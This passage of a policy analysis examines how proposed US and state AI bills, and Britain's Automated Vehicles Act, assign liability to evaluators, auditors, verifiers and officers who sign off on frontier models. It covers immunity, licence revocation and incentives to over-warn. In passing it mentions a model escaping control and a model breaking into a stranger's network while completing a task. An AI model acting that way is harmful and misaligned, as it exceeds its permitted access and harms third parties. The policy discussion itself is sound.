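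An employed evaluator would have trouble adding tests because her employer sets the schedule. She could put more objections and caveats in writing, which protects her if someone senior overrules her. If her own signature approves the system, the same caveats could be used against her, and the companies that admitted weak controls fared badly. Whether caveats protect or expose her therefore depends on if the law treats her as an adviser or as the person who approved the release. Employer indemnity would not remove her fear, since doctors in English and military hospitals practise defensively even though their employers pay the damages.

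An outside auditor can protect herself most easily by stating less. She could approve the developer's procedures without giving an opinion on the model, as TÜV said it had done with breast implants. Research nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio might withdraw, because refusing would cost them little income, as it did the rating agencies. Large assessment firms would stay if they could buy insurance, since certification is their business. The number of European device certifiers has been growing, which suggests that a market for paid certification can survive uncertain liability.

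A professional deployer would probably follow the AI's warnings more often and record a second look. The jury experiments suggest this, as does the extra testing that military patients received when they could sue. Most doctors have insurance, so the change would probably be small, perhaps a few percentage points in how often they overrule the AI.

| Signer | Likeliest response | Confidence | What would show the forecast wrong within three years |
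|---|---|---|---|
| Company officer | More internal sign-offs and records, few extra refusals | About 70% | Officers covered by the law delay or cancel noticeably more releases than officers elsewhere, without an accident to prompt them |
| Employed evaluator | More written objections and caveats, about the same testing | About 55% | Testing time per release rises sharply, or reports list fewer untested risks |
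| Outside auditor | Narrower statements at higher fees | About 75% | Assessments cover as many risks as before at similar prices |
| Outside auditor at a research nonprofit | Withdraws from formal sign-off | About 50% | Most nonprofits that test models today also sign under the new law |
| Professional deployer | Overrules AI warnings less often and records a second look | About 75% | Military radiologists overrule the AI as often for patients who can sue as for soldiers who cannot |

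## How proposed AI laws would treat the people who sign

The forecasts in the last section assumed a law that makes individuals liable for careless sign-off. The American bill with the most detailed rules on signatures would instead require named people to sign, and it would then protect their organisation from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be badly protected.

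Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with four cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as awaiting action by two House committees. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. Trahan has since revised the bill. None of these texts is law, and any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the clauses matter mostly as models for the next attempt.

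### Who would have to sign

The July bill puts heavier duties on larger developers:

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None | Nobody |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Yearly audit | Lead auditor |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | Yearly audit, plus a report from an independent verification organisation at least every six months | Lead auditor and the organisation's lead partner |

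The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. A developer with a weak framework can therefore get a clean audit by following it.

The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its fixes are good enough. It sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The lead partner certifies four things:

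- the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material;
- the organisation was qualified to do the work;
- it had no conflicts of interest;
- the assessment followed the regulations.

A chief executive who certifies accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act vouches for them only to the best of her knowledge. The lead partner's certificate under the bill has no such qualification, although nobody can be sure that a report on a frontier model omits nothing material. An honest mistake would probably not make the certificate an offence, because elsewhere the bill forbids only knowing misstatements and omissions, but the wording still gives the partner a reason to include everything in the report.

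The person who signs must apply a test close to the rule for society in the earlier model. The bill defines protection as acceptable when an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. But what she and her organisation stand to lose depends little on that comparison.

### Almost complete immunity from suits

An organisation that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune, under federal and state law, from claims for loss if one of that model's catastrophic risks came true. The one exception is that people who were seriously injured, or representatives of people who were killed or seriously injured, could sue in federal court for "willful misconduct".

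The bill takes its definition of that phrase from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency products. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. An evaluator who recklessly and knowingly skipped an essential test might well not meet this definition.

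The procedure makes a claim even harder to win. The injured person must prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An organisation that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The injured person also gets no access to internal documents until the court has dealt with any motion to dismiss, so they would have to describe what the evaluators intended without having seen those documents.

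The immunity protects verifiers most in the largest disasters. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of property damage. A company that lost $5 billion when a model wrecked its systems could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied, because the exception to the immunity covers only death and physical injury. But an accident that injured ten people might not count as a catastrophic risk coming true, in which case the verifier could be sued for ordinary negligence.

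It is unclear whether the lead partner could be sued. The bill gives immunity to the organisation and does not mention the people who work for it, whereas the 2005 law expressly covers officials, agents and employees. A victim could argue that the partner who signed is still liable for ordinary carelessness. A court might reject this, since an organisation can act only through people. The victim would also have to show that the partner owed a duty of care to a stranger. The omission looks like an oversight, but if it remained, victims would find it easiest to sue the person with the fewest assets.

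She is also subject to existing criminal law. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government can bring up to five years in prison, and her report goes directly to a federal official. The immunity covers claims for loss, so it would not prevent prosecution.

The audit clause gives compliance auditors no immunity. A lead auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises would face ordinary negligence claims, while a verifier who judges whether those promises were adequate would face almost none, so an audit firm would have a reason to seek a verifier's licence. If the firm audited and verified the same developer, it could argue that the immunity covered both jobs, because the immunity clause protects a licensed organisation against claims over any model it has assessed.

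The evaluator in the earlier model would sign off on any system once the chance of a court blaming her fell to 1%. The bill would probably push that chance well below 1%.

There is still a reasonable case for giving verifiers immunity. An organisation with $5 million could not compensate the victims of a $20 billion disaster, so victims lose little if they cannot sue it, and they can still sue the developer. Insurers are withdrawing from AI, and the rating agencies showed in 2010 how quickly certifiers can refuse when they face a new liability. Immunity also removes the incentive to write records to impress a jury. However, anaesthetists learned what was killing their patients partly from the files of finished lawsuits, and immune verifiers would produce very few such files.

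### A licence that one bad model can end

With damages mostly gone, the remaining threat is losing the licence. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write regulations listing the findings that require revocation. One such finding is that models the organisation verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable protection.

The Under Secretary does not have to show that anyone was hurt or that the organisation was careless. A verifier that ran every known test but missed a previously unknown danger could lose its licence, so the rule resembles strict liability with a fixed penalty. It has the problem Shavell described, because the verifier loses one licence whether the model could have done $2 billion of harm or $200 billion.

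Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work does not hold up in practice. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, its co-founder Andrew Freedman called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July text, verifiers would be accountable to a regulator and hardly ever to a victim.

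The organisation can keep its licence if it proves that it identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended adequate fixes. It must also prove that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out those fixes, and not because of any shortcoming in the organisation's own work.

### Why it pays to flag everything

Suppose a verifier finds 60 possible weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. Ten look serious. The other 50 look minor, but each has a 1% chance of leaving the model inadequately protected. If the verifier reports only the ten that look serious, there is about a 40% chance that it has left out at least one important weakness. If that came to light, the verifier would lose its licence.

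If the licence is worth $10 million in future profit, listing the 50 minor weaknesses is worth up to $4 million to the organisation. Each entry needs a recommended fix, but even at a day per entry, one person could finish in ten weeks. The developer then receives 60 warnings, 50 of which the verifier privately considers unimportant, and its engineers may take longer to reach the ten that matter.

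The exception also rewards severe recommendations. A verifier might find a flaw in the network that is supposed to keep a model off the internet. A cheap patch would work nine times out of ten, and the developer would install it. Rebuilding the whole system would certainly work, but the developer would refuse to pay for it. Recommending the patch is better for the public, but if the patch fails, the verifier's licence is at risk because the developer followed its advice. If the verifier recommends the rebuild, its licence is safe, but the flaw stays in place.

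### What holds this back

The strongest check is that the lead partner must also sign an opinion on the developer's response to a report. The developer has 14 days after receiving the report to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The lead partner then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether those actions are adequate, and the developer must pass it to the Under Secretary. In the network example, she would have to write that the developer's refusal leaves the model inadequately protected. If she thought a danger was imminent, the organisation would also have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

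To give an opinion, the signer has to decide which weaknesses matter. If a developer fixes the ten serious ones and ignores the other 50, she must say whether that is enough. If she says yes, she has in effect declared the 50 unimportant, and she can hardly blame the developer when one of them leads to a failure. If she says no, she keeps her protection but rejects a model she believes is safe.

A verifier who repeatedly refused to sign off would risk being replaced, because the developer chooses its verifier. The bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but it mostly leaves verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest to later regulations. Commercial pressure to be lenient could offset some of the pressure to warn excessively, but not necessarily by the right amount.

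A developer would also not have to stop a release because of an adverse opinion. The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to respond to a report, but it sets no fine for responding and declining to make the fix. Regulations could fill that gap. Otherwise the government would have to use its emergency powers.

The bill also requires a verifier to send a supplemental report within seven days if it learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability. This duty is sensible because models change quickly, but if the verifier missed something at the start, its supplemental report would be good evidence that the original assessment was deficient, which is a ground for revocation. Staying silent is also a ground for revocation, but only if somebody finds out. Companies that had weak accounting controls faced a similar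 choice, and those that admitted the weakness fared badly for it.

When setting minimum requirements for assessments, the Under Secretary could soften most of these incentives by making verifiers rank weaknesses by severity and give a probability for each. Readers could then see which warnings the verifier took seriously, and the exception could protect only verifiers who had ranked a weakness high enough.

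There may also be too few verifiers for the threat of revocation to be credible. With only two or three licensed organisations, revoking one licence could leave a developer with no one to assess it, so a regulator might be reluctant to do it. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entry. The Under Secretary could also order a licensed verifier to produce a particular report, which limits its freedom to refuse an awkward job.

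### Officers and employees

The July bill does not require the person who can stop a release to sign anything, and no officer has to certify that a model is safe or that the developer followed its safety framework. The auditor must examine whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. The fines in the transparency and verification sections apply to developers.

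Officers would face personal penalties only after the government had intervened. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to break it, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. These penalties should cause little defensive practice, because an officer who has received an order knows exactly what not to do, but they also do nothing to make her careful before the order arrives.

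The earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had a section protecting whistleblowers, including employed evaluators, from retaliation, but the July bill does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is nearly right, though any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping control. An employee who knew only that her employer was ignoring its own framework would have no channel for reporting it and no protection. Written objections protect an evaluator much less if her boss can dismiss her for making them.

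### The bills of December 2026

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act now has two competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three and describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations. Obernolte is not formally attached to it. The comparison doesn't cover the signatures or the immunity clause, so the July wording on both may be out of date.

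The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, with no end date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft's bar on state rules would have lasted three years. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It too uses independent verification organisations. Approval changes the consequences of a missed danger for everybody involved, because the government has also accepted the model. A verifier may feel safer if an official makes the final decision, and the official may rely on the verifier's report. In the Nimrod case, each signer relied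 on someone else's reading in the same way.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. These evaluators would largely be free of personal liability, because a claim over a federal employee's carelessness at work generally goes against the government. The government, in turn, is often immune for judgments that involve discretion. The evaluators would be in much the same position as military doctors, so some defensive practice would probably remain.

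The SAFE draft makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model breaks into a stranger's network while trying to finish a task, no human meant to do it, and the victim may struggle to show which human was careless. When the company is liable, the victim doesn't have to find a guilty signer. Company liability also puts the cost on the party with the most money and the most control over training, and gives the company a reason to want frank evaluators. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has also drafted model bills on developer liability.

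How well liability would work depends on details such as whether a careful developer has a defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a governance blueprint for lacking this kind of detail. The blueprint proposes liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", but the institute argues that it states this only as a principle, even though liability would give the blueprint's other duties consequences. The institute also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

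Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they would grow about 32-fold before those measures took effect.

### The signature in California's vetoed bill

Californian legislators had already tried to require company officers to sign. The signing requirement changed several times in Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

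In early drafts, a developer that wanted to avoid most of the bill's duties had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a model having certain hazardous capabilities. Other developers had to certify every year, also under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate.

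Critics said that engineers could go to prison for an honest mistake about what a model could do. Wiener replied, correctly, that perjury requires deliberate lying. But a signer who reads "penalty of perjury" above her name may not make that distinction, and doctors' behaviour suggests that beliefs about legal risk matter as much as the risk itself. In August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury provisions, leaving civil penalties. Perjury is a crime the officer herself commits, so the change moved the threat away from her and towards the company.

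The final statement of compliance, still signed by a senior officer, was also better designed. It had to include an assessment of the risk that the safety plan would not be enough, even if followed, and describe how the officer had checked compliance, what material she had reviewed, what testing supported the statement and which outsiders she had relied on. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, and under a rule like this it would have had to admit that or lie. Officers might still have learned to list hundreds of documents they had only skimmed. But a court can check whether an officer read a report far more easily than whether she was right about a frontier model.

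SB 1047 would also have required a yearly outside audit signed by the lead auditor. The July 2026 bill uses almost the same words for its auditor but drops the officer's statement.

### State laws in force, and the suit against OpenAI

The state laws that passed are milder on individuals. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. It fines the developer up to $1 million per violation and does not require an officer's signature. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects an honest evaluator whose judgment turns out wrong. It also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report serious dangers.

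New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. The Illinois legislature has also passed a frontier safety bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus on published safety frameworks in frontier AI regulation. A framework is a company's promise, so this consensus favours enterprise liability over personal liability.

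California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Press reports name the company as the defendant, which means the state does not have to prove which executive approved what. But if the case reaches discovery, when the parties exchange documents, outsiders may learn for the first time who signed off on the evaluation and what they had read.

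### Protecting developers that pass

Some proposals would protect the developer that receives a favourable evaluation instead of the person who gives it. California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. An early version would have given developers of certified models a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, which later praised the FRONTIER Act, supported the idea. The bill stalled in the state Senate.

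For a model with a 1.5% risk of doing $20 billion of harm, such a shield could save the developer up to $300 million in expected damages. The developer would pay well for a certificate and look for a certifier likely to grant one. If the evaluator in the earlier model stood to gain $2 million rather than $50,000 from approving, her limit would rise from 2% to 80%. The shield does encourage developers to be assessed, which helps where assessment is voluntary. But it would need certifiers who lose something for being lenient, and combining it with the July bill's immunity would leave victims with hardly anyone to sue.

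The July bill avoids that combination. It does not protect developers from ordinary lawsuits, and its limits on state law leave in place generally applicable rules such as negligence.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from suits by the clients of doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their models. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits and the specification meant to govern its behaviour. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. The professional would remain liable under the usual standard of care.

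This would leave a radiologist with fewer people to share the blame. A published error rate would help her decide when to trust the system, but it would also help a patient's lawyer argue that she should have known better. Because she would carry more of the blame, she would have even more reason to defer to the system's warnings. The developer could satisfy the condition with a document, and would then have less financial reason to fix an error it had disclosed.

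### The British rule on safety information

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 punishes individuals for a narrower fault than poor judgment. A company seeking government authorisation for a self-driving vehicle must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Anyone in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

The company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds safety information it should provide. It must also nominate an individual to be responsible for what it tells regulators, and that person can be guilty alongside the company. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. The nominated individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

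A signer commits this offence if she hides a bad test result, but not if she shows the regulator all her evidence, says that a vehicle is safe enough and turns out to be wrong. She therefore gains nothing from failing a good vehicle or declining hard cases, and her best protection is to disclose. Disclosure is also the verifier's best protection under the July bill, but her licence depends on the outcome as well, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

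A company with a duty not to withhold information could still send the regulator so many documents that the important ones are hard to find. The duty also does not penalise a company for failing to run a test, as there would be no result to hide. Britain has no experience with the offences yet, because the government does not expect the full authorisation scheme to start until the second half of 2027.

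### Who is exposed under each text

| Text and status | Who is exposed | For what fault | With what defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Verification organisation, for damages | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | Having followed the bill and regulations |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Verification organisation, through its licence | Verifying a model that proves inadequately protected, even without carelessness | It flagged the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and the developer did not make them |
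| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lead partner | Knowing falsehood, under existing criminal law; possibly negligence | Honest belief; a court might extend the organisation's immunity to her |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lead auditor | Carelessness or fraud, under existing law | Reasonable care |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Company officer | Wilfully breaking an emergency order | The breach was not wilful |
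| MONITOR Act, introduced December 2026 | Developer | Releasing a model without approval | Having approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Developer | Unintended actions by its models against third parties | Depends on the final text |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Senior officer in early drafts, mainly the developer in the final one | Perjury, later a civil violation | Honest belief, against perjury |
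| California's SB 53, in force | Developer | Breaking its published framework, failing to report, misleading statements | For statements, good faith and reasonableness |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | Developer | Breaking its safety and reporting duties | Compliance |
| SB 813, stalled | Developer without a certificate | Ordinary fault | In an early version, certification |
| RISE Act, introduced 2025 | Professional using the AI | Negligence | Reasonable care |
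| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not fully in force | Company and its nominated individual | False, misleading or withheld safety information | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |
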